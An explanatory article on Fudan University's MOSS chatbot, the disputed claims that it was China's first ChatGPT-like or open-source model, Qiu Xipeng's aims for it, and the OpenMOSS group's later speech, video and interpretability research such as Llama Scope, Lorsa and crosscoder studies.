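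The most informative test used 1,200 real requests that the team had kept out of training. MOSS's reply beat gpt-3.5-turbo's on 26.86% of them, tied on 31.89% and lost on 41.25%. MOSS won about 70% of its comparisons with Chinese Alpaca, an open model of similar size, and about the same share against its own earlier version. This was a good result for a university project, but the requests came from the same group of users whose questions had shaped the training data, and the paper doesn't explain who judged the replies.

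MOSS did worse on standard tests of knowledge. It roughly matched the average human rater on MMLU, but those raters were not experts and got only about a third of the questions right. On a test of toxic language, it had the lowest toxicity score of the five models compared, so the harmlessness training seems to have worked, at least in English.

Testers in February had noticed the same weakness with facts, telling Fudan's newspaper that MOSS often talked nonsense in a serious tone, though it did have "that ChatGPT flavour". Its Chinese was also worse than its English. The team told Xu and Wang that the model had been trained on over 300 billion English words and only about 30 billion Chinese ones, and that advertising and other junk on the Chinese internet made training less efficient.

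Qiu attributed the factual errors mainly to MOSS's small size. Shine's *Fudan's ChatGPT-like chatbot 'achieves fundamental functions'* (2023) gives ChatGPT's size as 175 billion parameters, ten times that of MOSS. That number is the published size of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and Sun and colleagues list ChatGPT's size as unknown. Qiu argued that people should judge such models more by their understanding and reasoning than by their store of facts, which a larger model or a search engine could supply. He also considered the smaller size an advantage because a company could run MOSS on its own machines.

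### Was it China's first?

Chinese media often call MOSS the country's first ChatGPT-like model, and some call it the first open-source one. These are different claims, because the weights were released two months after the public test.

| Model | Public could try it | Public could download weights |
|---|---|---|
| ChatYuan | 3 February 2023 | 17 January 2023 |
| MOSS | 20 February 2023 | 21 April 2023 |
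| ChatGLM | 14 March 2023 | 14 March 2023 (the 6-billion-parameter version) |

The open-source claim is wrong. Zeng and colleagues released ChatGLM-6B more than five weeks before the MOSS weights came out. The upload history of ClueAI's *ChatYuan-large-v1-paddle* (2023) shows that ChatYuan, a chatbot from a company in Hangzhou, came out even earlier. The MOSS paper adds to the confusion by listing MOSS in a table of open models under the date of its February test, when nobody outside the team could download it.

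ChatYuan also undermines the broader claim. Global Voices' *Will Chinese advanced AI chatbots survive China's online censorship?* (2023) called it China's first ChatGPT-style chatbot and reported that its developer suspended it after six days, citing a breach of regulations. Someone could still argue that ChatYuan was too weak to count as "ChatGPT-like", but then the claim depends on how one defines that term.

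新智元 also made a narrower claim, that MOSS was the first open conversational model in China with plug-in tools. This is more plausible because ChatGLM gained similar abilities only in its third generation, in October 2023. The group itself, in OpenMoss Lab's *Software & Tools*, calls MOSS "one of the earliest", which is accurate.

### What Qiu said he wanted from it

In the Fudan University interview, published on 5 March 2023, Qiu said he had built MOSS to test ChatGPT's approach on a smaller scale and to show that China was not behind in carrying it out. He also wanted to prove that an academic laboratory with limited resources could build such a model, and that large companies need not have a monopoly on the technology. His practical reason was that OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, and he doubted that foreign developers would ever put the Chinese language first.

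MOSS showed that a university team could build a working chatbot. It is weaker evidence against a monopoly, because the team started from a Salesforce model and relied on OpenAI's models to write the training conversations and judge MOSS's answers. Without those companies' models, the project would have cost far more than Fudan could spend.

Qiu hoped his group would remain a research institution "not driven by profit" and share its results freely with other academics and, within the law, with industry. He turned away investors that year, and the April release largely met these aims. He also hoped to expand the model to 50 or 100 billion parameters, but the April version still had 16 billion.

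He expected the next stage to be harder. The team had collected many instructions from users, he said, and giving the model values as well as abilities would require specialists to help with the design. The paper published a year later mentions no such specialists. It says that the team could not afford much human annotation and used GPT-4 to judge which answers were better, so in practice MOSS took many of its standards from OpenAI's models.

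Qiu said he hoped MOSS could become a foundation for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can solve problems as well as a person. He thought AGI might arrive in 5 to 10 years (2028 to 2033), and that people would then accept it as they now accept search engines.

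## What does the OpenMOSS group work on now?

OpenMOSS's two main research areas are models that process audio and visual input and generate speech, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a language model. MOSI turns the speech and vision research into products, while the interpretability papers below come from SII and Fudan.

### From text to speech and video

A language model can process sounds and images if they are converted into tokens, just as text is. Qiu's group used this approach in SpeechGPT and AnyGPT.

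For speech, an encoder network typically cuts a recording into short slices and turns each slice into a list of numbers, h. The tokenizer also has a codebook, a numbered list of typical slices e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on, learned from many recordings. It finds the entry closest to h:

k = argmin over j of ‖h − eⱼ‖²

The number k is the token. Developers add these audio tokens to the model's vocabulary and train the model on sequences that contain both text and sound. To speak, the model predicts audio tokens one after another, and a decoder looks up their codebook entries and converts these into a sound wave. Images work in much the same way, with patches of the picture in place of slices of sound.

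Rounding every slice to the nearest entry loses detail. Many tokenizers therefore use a second codebook for the remaining error, h − eₖ, a third for the error left after that, and so on. Each layer improves the sound but gives the model more to predict. With 1,024 entries per codebook, a token carries 10 bits, so eight layers at 12.5 slices a second need 1,000 bits a second, compared with about 256,000 for uncompressed speech of ordinary quality. The group's audio tokenizer has such layers, and its online demo lets users change them.

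MOSS-Speech (2025), which OpenMOSS calls a "true" speech-to-speech language model, answers speech with speech, without converting it to text or writing a text reply first. Many voice assistants still transcribe the user's speech, write a reply and read it aloud, which loses the speaker's tone and adds delay.

Of the 2026 models, MOSS-TTS turns text into speech, MOSS-Audio interprets recordings, MOSS-VL interprets images and video, and MOVA generates video with matching sound. According to 上观新闻's *模思智能完成超10亿元Pre-A轮融资，创始人邱锡鹏给出下一代AI新思考* (2026), MOSI released more than 20 models in about half a year. That article largely repeats the company's account. The total probably includes many small updates, since MOSS-VL and MOSS-Audio went through six versions in one week in April.

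OpenMOSS offers open weights for MOSS-Audio and an experimental video model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The smaller MOSS-Audio model had about 106,000 downloads when the page was captured, while the real-time version of the video model had 44. 上观新闻 also reports open releases of MOSS-VL-Realtime and of MOSS-Transcribe-Diarize, which transcribes conversations and labels the speakers.

MOSI wants to combine these abilities in a system called MOSS Live, which it said in October was coming soon. One model would keep watching, listening and talking while a second worked on harder tasks in the background. This would help when a user changes a request halfway through a sentence, making a correct answer to the first half useless.

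### Why a single neuron can be hard to read

Each layer of a Transformer has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, a running list of numbers for each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, that list has 4,096 numbers.

Many neurons in a language model respond to more than one concept. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of neurons that respond to both academic citations and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons. Concepts rarely interfere with each other because only a few are active at a time.

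Many such directions can fit in one space without any two being very similar. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) placed 131,072 random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the most similar pair had a cosine similarity of only 0.10, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

Neurons may be more useful than this account suggests. Researchers can explain some behaviour with about as few neurons as autoencoder features if they measure activity inside the MLP instead of at its output and use a better method for tracing effects. So the case for the methods below is weaker than it looked in 2024, when most researchers in the area assumed that neurons were the wrong unit.

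### The sparse autoencoder and Llama Scope

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate the mixed concepts. It takes the model's activity x at one point and computes

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z has one entry for each of many features, and f sets nearly all of them to zero. Each column of W_dec holds one feature's direction, so x̂ is a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Training adjusts the weights (W) and offsets (b) to bring x̂ close to x. Without the limit on non-zero entries, the network could copy x perfectly using features that explain nothing. Training doesn't specify what each feature should mean, so researchers name it afterwards by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly.

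Llama Scope, released in October 2024, is a collection of 256 of these autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B. Zhengfu He is the first author and Qiu the last, a place that usually goes to the senior researcher. The team covered all 32 layers at four positions:

- the residual stream after the layer
- the output of attention
- the output of the MLP
- the step from the MLP's input to its output, for which the team trained a variant called a transcoder

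At each position, the team trained one autoencoder with about 32,000 features and another with about 128,000. Google had already released a similar collection for its Gemma 2 models, but Llama was widely used, and ready-made autoencoders saved other researchers a lot of computing. The team also mentions reducing made-up answers and unsafe behaviour as possible uses.

The group started from the Top-K method, in which f keeps only the K strongest features, and changed it in three ways. First, they ranked features by strength multiplied by the length of the feature's column in W_dec, which measures how much each feature contributes to x̂. This removed the need to reset every column to length one after each training step. Second, they began training with 4,096 active features and reduced the number to 50 over the first tenth of the run, because a fixed K had left some features unused until halfway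 through. Third, after training, they replaced the fixed K with a threshold, so a token can activate more or fewer than 50 features and a feature is no longer dropped just because others are stronger.

Compared with ordinary sparse autoencoders, the Top-K versions used about 50 active features instead of 150 and reconstructed the model's activity at least as well. When the team replaced the residual stream at one middle layer with the larger autoencoder's reconstruction, the language model's prediction error still rose by 0.162. On the usual logarithmic scale, this means that the model gave the correct next token about 15% less probability on average. The error rose by only 0.090 in the version of Llama fine-tuned to follow instructions, although the autoencoders had not been trained on it. Qiu and his colleagues warn that this smaller rise may just reflect chat text being easier to predict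 after such a disturbance.

The autoencoders also worked fairly well on long documents. Their training passages had at most 1,024 tokens, and the reconstruction error was 12% higher at around 8,000 tokens.

To test whether people could understand the features, the team had GPT-4o describe 768 of them, each from its 20 strongest examples, and rate how consistent the pattern was. Top-K and ordinary features scored about the same. The researchers checked some by hand and found about 10% uninterpretable. They looked only at strong activations, so a feature whose strongest examples share a clear theme could still respond more weakly to unrelated text.

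Larger autoencoders had features for concepts that smaller ones lacked. The 128,000-feature autoencoder had a feature for Brexit, while the closest match in the smaller ones was a general feature for historical movements.

### Taking attention apart

Autoencoders describe what a model represents at one point, but not how attention brought the information there. Each Transformer layer has several attention heads, which weight the earlier tokens and collect information from them. Researchers understand a few heads well, such as induction heads, which help the model write "Potter" after "Harry" if the full name appeared earlier. But one attempt to interpret GPT-2's heads failed for more than 90% of them.

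He and colleagues suspected that heads have the same problem as neurons, with one head doing several jobs and one job spread over several heads. Their method, Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), replaces the 32 heads in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B with about 32,000 simpler ones, of which only 128 are active for any token. Each new head writes in a single direction, with strength

zᵢ = Σ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

where Aᵢⱼ is the weight that token i gives to token j, vⱼ is a single number read from token j, and the sum runs over the tokens up to i. A researcher can therefore see which words caused a head to activate. The team trained the new heads to reproduce the output of the original attention layer.

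The best example is the arithmetic prompt "36+62=", where three Lorsa heads carry information about the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. Another three heads identify 62 in the same way. The team found the heads by removing them and measuring the effect on the model's answer, which is stronger evidence of their role than a plausible description would be.

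Lorsa heads were about as easy to interpret as autoencoder features. In 24 statistical comparisons on Pythia-160M, a small research model, Lorsa did better in six, worse in three and the same in 15. The heads are not fully independent. In the Llama version, groups of 128 share the weights that determine which tokens they attend to, because the method worked much worse when the team simplified that part. Most of the heads never activated, which wasted much of the computation.

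In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) found a likely cause of that waste. They measured how many dimensions each part of a model uses by splitting its activity into perpendicular directions and calculating each direction's share p of the total strength. The effective number of dimensions is exp(−Σ p log p), the exponential of the entropy that Qiu's segmentation work used in 2017. It equals 4,096 if all 4,096 directions are equally strong, and falls as a few dominate.

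| Part of the model | Effective share of dimensions | Share needed to recover 99% of the language model's performance |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | about 60% | 39.1% |
| MLP output | about 90% | 95.3% |
| Residual stream | about 90% | 96.9% |

(The last column is for a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B.)

An autoencoder normally starts with features that point in random directions. When it is trained on attention outputs, many of these features point in directions with almost no activity and never become useful. The Llama Scope paper had described these "dead" features as rarely a problem, but when Wang and colleagues checked the Llama Scope autoencoders, they found many more dead features in those trained on attention outputs than in the others. They therefore started all the features inside the part of the space that the model uses. Together with an optimizer suited to sparse updates,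 this cut dead features from 87% to below 1% in an autoencoder with a million features.

By April 2026 the group had combined these pieces. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* had introduced a way to follow a model's computation step by step by replacing its MLPs with more readable parts. OpenMOSS added Lorsa so that the trace also covers attention. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that anyone could run the combined method on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. The tool shows which pairs of features made one token attend to another. The release is called Llama Scope 2, although it covers Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B rather than a Llama model. Qwen3-1.7B is small, and tracing one answer in it is far from explaining a frontier system.

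### When features form during training

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) examines how features develop during training, whereas most interpretability work studies finished models. The team used 32 saved versions of two Pythia models, from before the first training step to step 143,000. They trained a crosscoder, an autoencoder with one shared list of features but separate encoder and decoder weights for each saved version. If a feature does not yet exist in a version, the crosscoder's training pushes the feature's decoder column for that version towards zero length. The column's length therefore shows when a feature appears and how strong it becomes.

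Some features were present at random initialization and slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. Before that, the model had mainly learned how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow others. Features that respond to the previous word appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which detect repeated sequences, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

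More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31 across 100 features, with Claude Sonnet 4 rating their complexity. Timing therefore accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in complexity.

The team also linked features to behaviour. For example, the model has to ignore the singular "desk" to continue "The teachers near the desk" with "are". Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that mark the end of phrases like "near the desk". Removing a few tens of features ruined performance on such tasks, and keeping only those features restored it. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks were simple and that both models came from one family.

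The study later appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Its claim to be the first to use crosscoders to study training needs some qualification, because another team published *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) in the same month. That team also used Pythia and found that features which first detected particular tokens later represented more abstract grammatical categories, which makes the general finding more credible.

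### How much do the features explain?

A good interpretability score may be weak evidence of what a model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with randomized weights. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge whether examples were marked correctly. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones, especially in the larger models.

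A random network can't have learned any concepts, but it still preserves some of the structure of its input. A feature that responds only to the word "bridge" is easy to describe even when the network has done nothing interesting with the word. But Heap and colleagues found that features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens than those in random networks, which still responded to only one or a few.

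This weakens the evidence from the GPT-4o ratings in Llama Scope and from the comparison between Lorsa and autoencoders, neither of which used a random network as a baseline. It matters less for the arithmetic heads or the plural-noun features, because the researchers removed parts of the model and saw its behaviour change.

Another way to test a feature is steering, which means turning it up and checking whether the model's writing changes as expected. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, found sparse autoencoders worse at this than simple alternatives. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that much of the problem lay in how people choose and label features. Using Google's autoencoders, they matched features to the tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, instead of relying on descriptions written by a language model. Steering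 then came close to LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning, but it remained worse than asking the model in the prompt. They describe steering as controlled damage to the model and see its value mainly in research. That seems right to me as a reading of their results, but

 the result still rescues something: the features had more influence on the model than their old labels suggested.

Alibaba's Qwen Team is more ambitious about practical use. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides autoencoders for every layer of seven Qwen models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. It covers only the residual stream, while Llama Scope covered four positions in a single model. In one example, a Qwen model slipped into Chinese while answering an English question. The team suppressed a strongly active feature for Chinese, and the model then answered entirely in English. The team also used features to detect toxic text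 and to discourage language-mixing during fine-tuning. A developer that trains its own models can use features this way more easily than a university group studying someone else's.

### What Qiu expects next

In 2026, Qiu spoke publicly mostly about the group's other line of work, models that deal with the physical world. He spoke in July at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, and 澎湃新闻's *邱锡鹏：下一代AI缺的不是更多模态，而是理解情境* (2026) reported his views, mostly in paraphrase.

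Researchers disagree about whether language will remain central to AI as it moves into robots. Some expect sight, sound and movement to become as basic as language. Qiu thinks intelligence will still depend on language, because people use it to form abstract ideas and organise what they know. He sees connecting other kinds of information to language properly as the hard part. SpeechGPT and AnyGPT rest on the same assumption, so he has a stake in it. The assumption would look weaker if robots need skills that gain little from being linked to words, such as judging how hard to grip a cup.

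He also thinks models need an understanding of situations more than they need extra input channels. The article's example is 没关系 ("it's all right"), which can comfort someone or hide the speaker's disappointment. A model can transcribe the phrase correctly and still misinterpret what the speaker means. Reading millions of tokens at once doesn't help if the useful clue is a glance or something that happened earlier in the room. Qiu expects part of the solution to come from software around the model that selects and prepares such information, much as coding tools give a model access to files and tests.

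He also predicted that AI may design the next generation of AI. He suggested first improving coding models and agents, then having them look for better designs for multimodal models. He was cautious about forecasts in general and pointed out that even GPT, which looked like a sudden revolution in 2023, had developed step by step.

According to 上观新闻, MOSI uses "AI for AI" to mean that some models generate speech, images and video for training, while others evaluate and filter the results before the next round. The group has worked in a similar way since 2023, when it used OpenAI's models to generate the conversations that trained MOSS and to evaluate its answers.
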